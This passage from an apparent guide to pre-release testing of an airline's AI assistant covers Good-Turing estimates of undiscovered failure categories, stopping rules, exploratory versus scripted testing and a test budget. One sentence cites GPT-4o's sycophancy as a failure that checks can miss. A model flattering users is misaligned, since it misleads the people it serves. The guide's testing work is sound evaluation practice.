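A fuzzer's random inputs don't closely resemble the way customers use software. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same estimate to reports from people who try software before its release. If s of the n reports describe a defect that nobody else reported, they take s/n as an upper bound on the probability that a user will encounter an undiscovered defect. This bound requires no assumption about how many defects exist or how common they are.

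They call the bound conservative because it treats every defect seen once as part of an endless supply of unseen ones. Some of those defects are really ordinary ones that happened to appear once, so s/n is too high on average. But "on average" is important. They tested the bound on artificial populations, including one with 20 equally common defects:

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
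|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 reports, the "upper bound" was below the true value in almost half the samples. The estimate avoids understating the risk only on average, not in every sample as the paper claims. Developers should add a margin for sampling error, which the paper mentions as an option.

The estimate also depends on whether n counts failures or conversations. Every simulated user in this population meets exactly one defect, whereas most of the airline's customers meet none. If the testers found their 200 failures in 4,000 random conversations, the chance that the next *failure* is of a new kind is about 5/200, but the chance that the next *conversation* contains a new kind of failure is about 5/4,000, or one in 800.

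The bound assumes that the reports are independent and come from real encounters with defects in one version of the software. Public bug lists don't meet these assumptions, because people report most defects only once, no matter how many users encounter them. If an airline's bug list has one entry per defect, s/n is 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest using automatic crash records instead, but they haven't tested the bound on any real data.

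They also claim that it covers defects hidden behind other defects, since a customer has to get past the first to reach the second. This holds for the software in its current state, but developers usually fix the defects they find. Suppose the refund tool has a known crash that affects 10% of customers. Once the developers fix the crash, those customers may all receive the wrong refund. No customer could reach that second defect before the repair, so it wasn't part of the missing mass. The testers need a new sample after such a repair.

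### Stopping after 20 transcripts

Many people stop reading transcripts when they no longer find anything new. Suppose the airline's rule is to stop after 20 transcripts in a row without a new failure category. A category that appears in 5% of transcripts has a 36% chance of being absent from 20 independent transcripts (0.95²⁰ = 0.358). To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the testers need to read 59 transcripts, or 299 if the category appears in only 1% of them.

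The rule is even weaker than the 36% suggests, because the testers apply it after every transcript, which gives them many chances to stop. If one transcript in 20 contains a new category and this rate never falls, the testers will still see a run of 20 without a new category after an average of only 36 transcripts.

The rule also ignores most of the evidence. If a tester has read 100 transcripts and four categories have each appeared in only one transcript, the tester can expect about four new categories per 100 further transcripts. At that rate, the next 20 would contain nothing new about 44% of the time. Husain and Shankar's minimum of 100 traces makes this kind of rule safer, but a final run of traces with no new categories is still no more informative.

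Böhme's experiments show the same weakness in practice. At 12 hours into the image-library test, the last new path had appeared 18 minutes earlier. At 24 hours, it had appeared only 31 seconds earlier, which would suggest that discovery was speeding up, but the estimated chance of a new path had fallen almost tenfold. The fuzzer's own stopping rule, based on completing a cycle without a new path, would have ended the test of one program after six hours, with about 1,040 paths found, although the number reached about 1,360 by 48 hours. It would have continued the test of another program beyond 48 hours, when only about a dozen paths remained to be found in the next 52 hours.

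A better rule is to stop when the estimated missing mass, plus a margin for error, falls below a limit set in advance. But testers who recalculate f₁/n after every failure and stop as soon as it falls below the limit tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this with an "anytime-valid" bound on the missing mass, which holds however often testers check it and whenever they stop. Without such a bound, testers can choose the sample size beforehand and calculate the estimate once.

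### How the list grows with more failures

The testers can also forecast how many new categories a larger sample would reveal. A formula that Böhme takes from ecology predicts about three more in the next 200 failures. Ecologists usually avoid forecasting beyond twice the original sample size, because larger samples start to reveal categories so rare that the first sample gave no evidence of them.

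Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, extrapolated much further. They repeatedly asked nine language models to name diseases and mathematical theorems, then estimated how many each model would name if they collected 100 times as many answers. They used a version of the Good-Turing estimator that reduces the variance of long-range forecasts. For GPT-4o, they counted 702 theorems and estimated a total of 1,189.

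Some of their results contradict each other. They estimated that Mistral 7B could name 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body, but only 1,276 diseases of any kind. The narrower total also exceeded the broader one for two other models in mathematics, bringing the total to three of the 18 comparisons. The forecasts may still be useful as rough indications, but an airline shouldn't plan its testing around a forecast for 20,000 failures based on its first 200.

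*The Architecture of Errors* postulates that, for any single, stable deployment, the number of failure categories grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures, until it reaches a ceiling. If growth follows this limit, finding five more categories takes about 15 times as many failures, and ten more takes about 220 times as many.

The measured evidence consists of final category counts for three sets of failures. Each set had about 8 to 20 categories, though the sets ranged from about 10,000 to 300,000 failures. These counts are compatible with logarithmic growth, but they also depend on how finely each research team divided its categories. ErrorMap, the source of one of the lists, allowed at most 25 categories at each level, so its list can't show that the underlying failures stop at about 20 kinds.

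The paper also considers a power law, which describes how the number of different words grows as a text gets longer. The choice of rule makes a big difference to the airline, which has found 14 categories in 200 failures. Reaching 19 would take about 3,000 failures under the logarithmic rule, using the paper's planning value, but about 370 under a power law in which the number of categories grows with the square root of the number of failures.

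According to *The Architecture of Errors*, nobody has published a curve showing how many categories from any list of language model errors appear in samples of different sizes. The airline can make its own by taking random subsets of 25, 50, 100 and 200 failures and counting the categories in each. Averaging over many random orders, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does with 150, would keep the curve from depending on which failures happened to come first. The curve would describe only the current assistant and its current customers, so a new booking tool or refund policy could require a new one.

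### Where the estimates break

All these estimates depend on how often each category appears, so they can be wrong if anything changes the counts without revealing new failures. The table shows how such changes affect the airline's estimate.

| What the testers do | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|
| Keep the original 200 failures | 5/200 = 2.5% |
| Find ten more failures like each of the five rare ones | 0/250 = 0% |
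| Make a near-copy of every failure | 0/400 = 0% |
| Merge the five rare categories into "other" | 0/200 = 0% |
| Split a category of 30 failures into 12, ten of them seen once | 15/200 = 7.5% |
| Keep one example of each category | 14/14 = 100% |

The second row describes what a good red teamer does. After finding that the assistant fails a stranded customer, they try several more stranded customers. This is a sensible way to study that failure, but it doesn't make an unknown category any less likely. Automated searches that build on earlier successes also concentrate on known failures, so testers should calculate the missing mass from a separate random sample.

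An adaptive search can also make the estimate too low if its rate of discovery suddenly rises afterwards. Ten minutes into one of Böhme's tests, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and the formula predicted that it would reach 71.7% after five more minutes. It reached 83.3%, because it had started building on more productive inputs.

Near-copies are common in ordinary data too. One customer may open three conversations about the same wrong booking, so a category seen once is counted three times. The testers should count those conversations as one failure. They should still keep similar failures from different customers, because the estimate depends on those repeats.

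Splitting and merging are harder to judge because there is no single correct level of detail. "Stated a rule the airline doesn't have" could be one category or a dozen, one for each rule. At the finer level, the next failure is more likely to need a new label, so the testers have to fix the level before counting and use it throughout. Even then, different wordings of the same category can be counted as separate categories. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* notes that its software leaves some paraphrases unmerged, which increases the number of items seen once, so it treats its estimates as upper bounds.

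If a failure can have several labels, the count also has to change. Böhme's version for this case divides the number of categories found in only one test by the total number of labels. With 200 failed conversations, 300 labels and five categories that each appear in only one conversation, the chance that the next label is new is 5/300, or 1.7%. The expected number of new categories in the next failed conversation is still 5/200.

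If the test sample differs from real use, the estimated missing mass applies to the sample and not to real use. Suppose half of the 200 failures are in English, and only one of the five rare categories comes from that half. If English accounts for 80% of failures in use, the weighted estimate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 4% = 1.6%, compared with 2.5% unweighted. As with failure rates, reweighting corrects only for differences the testers have recorded.

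Rare failures may also come in clusters. Böhme compares them to the species of Madagascar, which a survey of the world's rainforests would miss if nobody visited the island. Some programs run large parts of their code only when a file begins with the right code number. Similarly, the assistant might use a separate booking system for customers who enter a corporate travel code. Until the sample includes such a customer, it can't include any of that system's failures, and failures found elsewhere are no evidence of them.

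Collecting more data won't help if the testers' method never produces a customer who changes their mind. Suppose every test consists of one customer message. The testers could collect 10,000 failures, see every category many times and estimate a missing mass of zero. That would be a good estimate for single messages, but it would leave out the customers who change their minds, who account for about 45% of the failures in the earlier example.

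A more direct check is to draw fresh failures from real conversations and count how many don't fit any category on the existing list. If 12 out of 100 don't fit, the list misses about 12% of real failures, even if the Good-Turing estimate from the test dataset is zero. This check still depends on someone recognizing each failure, so it wouldn't have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy if nobody had scored the answers for flattery.

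## Dividing a budget between coverage and exploration

Suppose the airline has a budget of 1,000 test conversations, counting every one that a person has to write, hold or read. The testers can divide them among three sources.

| Source | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Planned items from the matrix | Scores that the testers can compare between slices and versions | Failures outside its dimensions |
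| Exploration, such as red teaming | Failures nobody has named | A failure rate for real use |
| A random sample of real conversations | The failure rate in use, and some discovery | Most rare failures |

Adding a planned item makes a named comparison slightly more precise, adding an exploratory conversation might reveal a new kind of failure, and adding a random conversation does a little of both.

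A count of discoveries also doesn't measure how many users they affect; only a sample of users reflects that. As Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out, ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

### What 250 random conversations miss

If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the probability that n random conversations include no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ, as with the 20 transcripts earlier.

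| Share of conversations with the failure | Chance that 250 conversations miss it | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 0.2% | 124 |
| 1% | 8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 78% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 29,956 |

The top row is the failure that occurs when a customer changes their mind, and 250 random conversations would almost certainly include it. Reading that many takes about 21 hours at five minutes each. Finding a failure that occurs in 0.1% of conversations, with the confidence used in the last column, takes about 250 hours.

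These figures assume that the reader recognizes every failure. If the reader notices only half the instances of a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations, the chance of missing it entirely rises from 8% to 29%.

Directed search helps when a failure is common in rare circumstances. Suppose the payment system times out in 0.2% of conversations, and the assistant then double-charges the customer in three quarters of those. Only 0.15% of all conversations contain the failure, so testers who read 250 random ones would have a 69% chance of missing it. If they made the payment system time out on purpose, they would have only a 0.4% chance of missing it in four conversations. They could also search the logs for real time-outs and read those conversations.

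Both shortcuts require somebody to think of time-outs. Random reading doesn't require a guess, so it is enough for failures that are common and easy to recognize. Directed search makes more sense for rare failures that do serious harm. If the failure occurred in 0.15% of a million conversations a year, 1,500 customers would be charged twice.

### Scripted against exploratory testing

Software testers face a similar choice. In scripted testing, they write cases with inputs and expected results, then run them. In exploratory testing, they design and run tests at the same time, using each result to decide what to try next.

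Three experiments compared exploratory and scripted testing on jEdit, an open-source text editor to which researchers had added faults. Itkonen and colleagues published the original in 2007. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) repeated it without a time limit. *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) included professionals and gave both approaches the same total time. In each pair of numbers below, the exploratory result comes first.

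| | Original | Replication | Afzal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 79 students | 51 students | 46 students, 24 practitioners |
| Time limit for testing | 90 minutes per approach | None | 90 minutes, including writing cases |
| Average hours, including writing cases | 1.5 / 8.5 | 4.6 / 19.5 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| Defects found per person | 7.04 / 6.37 | 5.47 / 6.06 | 8.34 / 1.83 |
| False reports per person | About twice as many with scripts | 1.84 / 2.90 | 0.77 / 1.26 |

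In the two student experiments, scripted and exploratory testing found about the same number of defects, and the small differences could be due to chance. Scripted testing took four to six times as long and produced significantly more false reports, which are duplicates, reports nobody can understand, or reports of defects that don't exist.

Afzal and colleagues' participants found 292 defects by exploring and 64 with scripts. Most of this gap probably comes from the time limit. Students in the original study had spent an average of seven hours writing their test cases before the session, while the scripted group here had to write and run theirs within 90 minutes. The experiment shows that exploration finds more defects when time is very short, but not that it finds more than a finished set of test cases would.

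The difference in false reports wasn't statistically significant in this third experiment, and the figures are inconsistent. The paper gives a total of 27 for exploratory testing, but its counts for students and practitioners add up to 44, the same as the scripted total.

For the airline, it matters more whether exploration finds *different* failures. In the replication, the students found 46 distinct defects. They found 40 by exploring and 44 with scripts, so only two came from exploration alone and six from scripts alone. This is discouraging for anyone who expects exploration to reveal what a plan misses. However, the same students wrote the cases and did the exploring, with the same training and a list of features to test, so they probably had the same blind spots both times.

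Spending more time exploring didn't clearly help. The correlation between the hours a student spent exploring and the number of defects found was 0.03, compared with 0.45 for hours spent running scripted cases. The correlation for exploring may understate the benefit of extra time, because weaker testers may have needed longer, but it is still a reason to explore in short sessions with several people.

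In both the original study and the replication, the students also thought their scripted testing had covered the features better, although it hadn't found significantly more defects. The airline could easily get the same impression from a full coverage matrix.

### What may not transfer to an AI assistant

The biggest difference between testing jEdit and testing the travel assistant is how much human time it takes to rerun a test. A person had to carry out every jEdit case by hand, which took an average of 5.4 hours in the replication, slightly longer than exploring. Software can send a saved message to the travel assistant and often grade the answer. If running the cases took no human time, the 14 hours that students spent writing them would equal about three rounds of exploration, so from the fourth release onward the plan would take less total time than exploring.

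An assistant's answers also vary. Afzal and colleagues counted a report as false if they couldn't reproduce the defect, which is sensible for a text editor. But an assistant that invents a refund rule in one in five conversations would often pass a retest and still mislead customers.

The participants had a user guide and already knew roughly how a text editor should behave. A tester who doesn't know the airline's fare rules may accept a wrong answer, however freely they explore.

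The editor also had many defects. The features tested in the replication contained 48, half of them planted, and Itkonen and Mäntylä say their results don't generalize to software with very few defects. They suggest exploring first to find most of the defects and then using more rigorous methods to find the rest, but they didn't test this.

### Levels of exploration

Testers can work from instructions that fall between a full script and none at all. Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues (2017), in *Exploratory Testing*, define five levels of exploration based on what the test charter (the tester's written instructions) specifies. The travel examples here are invented.

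| Level | What the charter specifies | Travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle | Only the system to test | "Try the assistant" |
| High exploration | One or more goals | "Find problems with refunds" |
| Medium | Goals and restrictions, such as risks or tools | "Find problems with refunds when payments are slow" |
| Low | The steps, but not the data | "Book a trip, cancel it, then ask for a refund" |
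| Fully scripted | The steps and the data | The same steps, with the exact messages |

In focus groups with 20 people at four companies, practitioners said the freer levels were better for finding unknown defects but made it harder to reproduce defects and trace coverage. One said that "every time we get new people in the team, we find new defects". These are opinions rather than measured results, and the participants hadn't used all five levels in their work.

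*A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues, 2017), by the same team, proposes a way to divide testing time between the levels. A group rates each level from 1 to 3 on 17 criteria, such as better learning or easier reproduction of defects, then distributes 100 imaginary dollars among the criteria according to how much each matters. A level's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the dollars given to that criterion. The group then divides testing time between the levels in proportion to their scores.

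Seven testers at Ericsson tried this method, and their ratings implied that the company, which mostly used scripts, should explore more. But the arithmetic makes that result almost inevitable. Even if scripted testing got a 3 on every criterion and the other four levels got a 1, its share would be only 3/7, or 43%. A level with the worst ratings would still get at least 1/13, or 8%. The method can help a team discuss its priorities, but the percentages aren't a good basis for a budget.

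For the airline, the medium level seems a good default for people who know a particular risk, and freestyle testing suits customer service agents who have seen many unusual requests. The low level is useful after a tester finds a failure, because the tester can keep the steps that led to it and vary the details to see whether it happens again.

### Choosing the next source with Good-UCB

Once the testers have some results, they can use them to decide where to search next. Good-UCB, an algorithm by Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, sends the next query to the source with the highest estimated missing mass plus a bonus for uncertainty. Its index for source i is

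fᵢ/nᵢ + C√(ln(4t)/nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of queries sent to that source, fᵢ is the number of categories it has produced exactly once, t is the total number of queries and C is a constant. The left-hand term is the Good-Turing estimate. The bonus is large for a source that the testers have hardly tried, and shrinks as they use it more.

Suppose the testers have held or read 200 conversations from three sources, and set C to 0.1.

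| Source | Conversations | Categories seen once | Estimate | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random real conversations | 120 | 3 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Simulated customers | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Simulated tool errors | 20 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The next conversation goes to tool errors. That source hasn't produced any failures, but 20 conversations are weak evidence. If seven more produce nothing new, the index for tool errors falls just below the one for simulated customers, and the search switches to simulated customers.

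The choice depends heavily on C. If C were 0.05, the indices would be 3.7%, 3.3% and 2.9%, which reverses the order. The testers should therefore set C before they see the results.

The estimate also assumes that each source produces independent results from a distribution that doesn't change. Simulated customers can meet this condition if the testers keep the prompts fixed, but red teamers can't, because they build on their earlier finds. If two sources produce the same failures, the testers also must not count a category as new when the other source has already revealed it.

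The index gives every new category the same value and every conversation the same cost. But an airline would rather find one double charge than three awkward greetings, and a conversation with an expert costs more than one with a simulated customer. Good-UCB chooses only among the sources on its list, so it can't select tool errors if nobody has listed them. It is probably most useful as a rough check between batches.

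### A 1,000-item plan in two rounds

The results in this example are invented. The testers spend 550 conversations in the first round and keep 450 until they know more.

They write 180 planned items, one for each cell. This gives them 45 items in each language and 36 for each request type, enough to notice large differences. Saban's FailureScope experiment also supports starting broadly, since spreading tasks over a taxonomy helped when there were 50 tasks but not when there were hundreds.

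They read 250 random conversations, the largest share, because no other source shows the failure rate in use. The remaining 120 go to exploration: 40 freestyle conversations with customer service agents, 40 with a general goal and 40 with deliberate tool errors. They try the most severe tool errors first because testing the strongest damage first worked well in M3-Test.

The first round has these results:

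- **Planned items.** The assistant fails seven of the 45 Swahili items and four of the other 135.
- **Random conversations.** It fails 13 of 250, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%. In six of the 13, the customer had changed their mind.
- **Exploration.** It fails 30 of 120. In nine of 12 conversations with a payment time-out, it charges the customer twice, a category missing from the taxonomy.

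The testers divide the second round as follows.

| Use | Round 1 | Round 2 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item per cell | 180 | 0 | Software can run the saved items again |
| Pairs with and without a change of mind | 0 | 80 | Six random failures suggest a missing dimension |
| The same 80 requests in Swahili and English | 0 | 160 | The Swahili result needs fresh items |
| Payment time-outs | 0 | 20 | Double charges are serious, and 12 conversations are few |
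| Random conversations | 250 | 130 | The testers have a rough failure rate and want to narrow it |
| Exploration | 120 | 60 | The testers now have several findings to measure |

The 60 exploratory conversations go to people who haven't tested the assistant before, in the hope that they have different blind spots.

In the second round, the 40 pairs give the same result as in the earlier example, with far more failures after a change of mind, so the testers add that dimension to the matrix.

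The Swahili result is less clear. The assistant fails eight of the 80 fresh requests in Swahili and three in English, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time. Luck probably raised Swahili's first-round failure rate, as is likely for any slice picked for a bad result. But the new result doesn't prove that the assistant works equally well in both languages, so the airline should test more Swahili requests before launching in Swahili.

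The assistant charges twice in 14 of the 20 new conversations with time-outs. According to the logs, time-outs occur in 0.2% of real conversations, so the estimated failure rate in use is 0.70 × 0.2% = 0.14%. Exploration alone couldn't have produced this estimate, since it shows only what happens once the payment system has timed out. The estimate assumes that real time-outs are like the simulated ones.

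Finally, the assistant fails seven of the 130 new random conversations. Together, the two samples contain 20 failures in 380 conversations, or 5.3%, with an interval of about 3% to 8%. Combining them makes sense only if the assistant stayed almost the same between rounds. The airline might reasonably fix the double charges in that time, since this would hardly change the overall rate. If it also fixed how the assistant handles changes of mind, the rate would change a lot, and the testers would have to report the samples separately.

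### Keeping the sets apart

The testers should store these conversations in separate sets, because combining them would make the failure rate meaningless.

Suppose the developers add the 30 failed exploratory conversations to the 250 random ones. The failure rate rises from 5.2% to 15.4% (43/280), although nothing has changed for customers. The developers then fix those 30 failures, but the assistant still fails the same 13 random conversations. The combined rate falls to 4.6% (13/280), which looks like a huge improvement but is now too low, because the 30 fixed conversations make up more than a tenth of the dataset.

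Adding all 120 exploratory conversations, including the successes, doesn't solve this. The combined rate would be 43/370, or 11.6%. Reweighting doesn't help either, because nobody knows how common each exploratory conversation is in real use.

The **discovery set** contains every exploratory attempt, with its instructions and result. The testers use it to count new categories and decide where to search next.

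The **regression set** contains confirmed failures, and the testers run it on every new version to check that old problems haven't returned. Since answers vary, they should run each item several times.

The **prevalence set** is a random sample of real conversations. The testers can copy its failures into the regression set, but they must leave them in the sample, or the estimated failure rate will be too low. They should draw a new sample for each reporting period, because developers may fix the failures in the conversations they have seen without fixing the underlying problem.

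The planned items form a separate set for comparing slices. If a new version passes 27 of the 30 items in the regression set, the testers should report "27 of 30 known failures fixed", not a 90% success rate.
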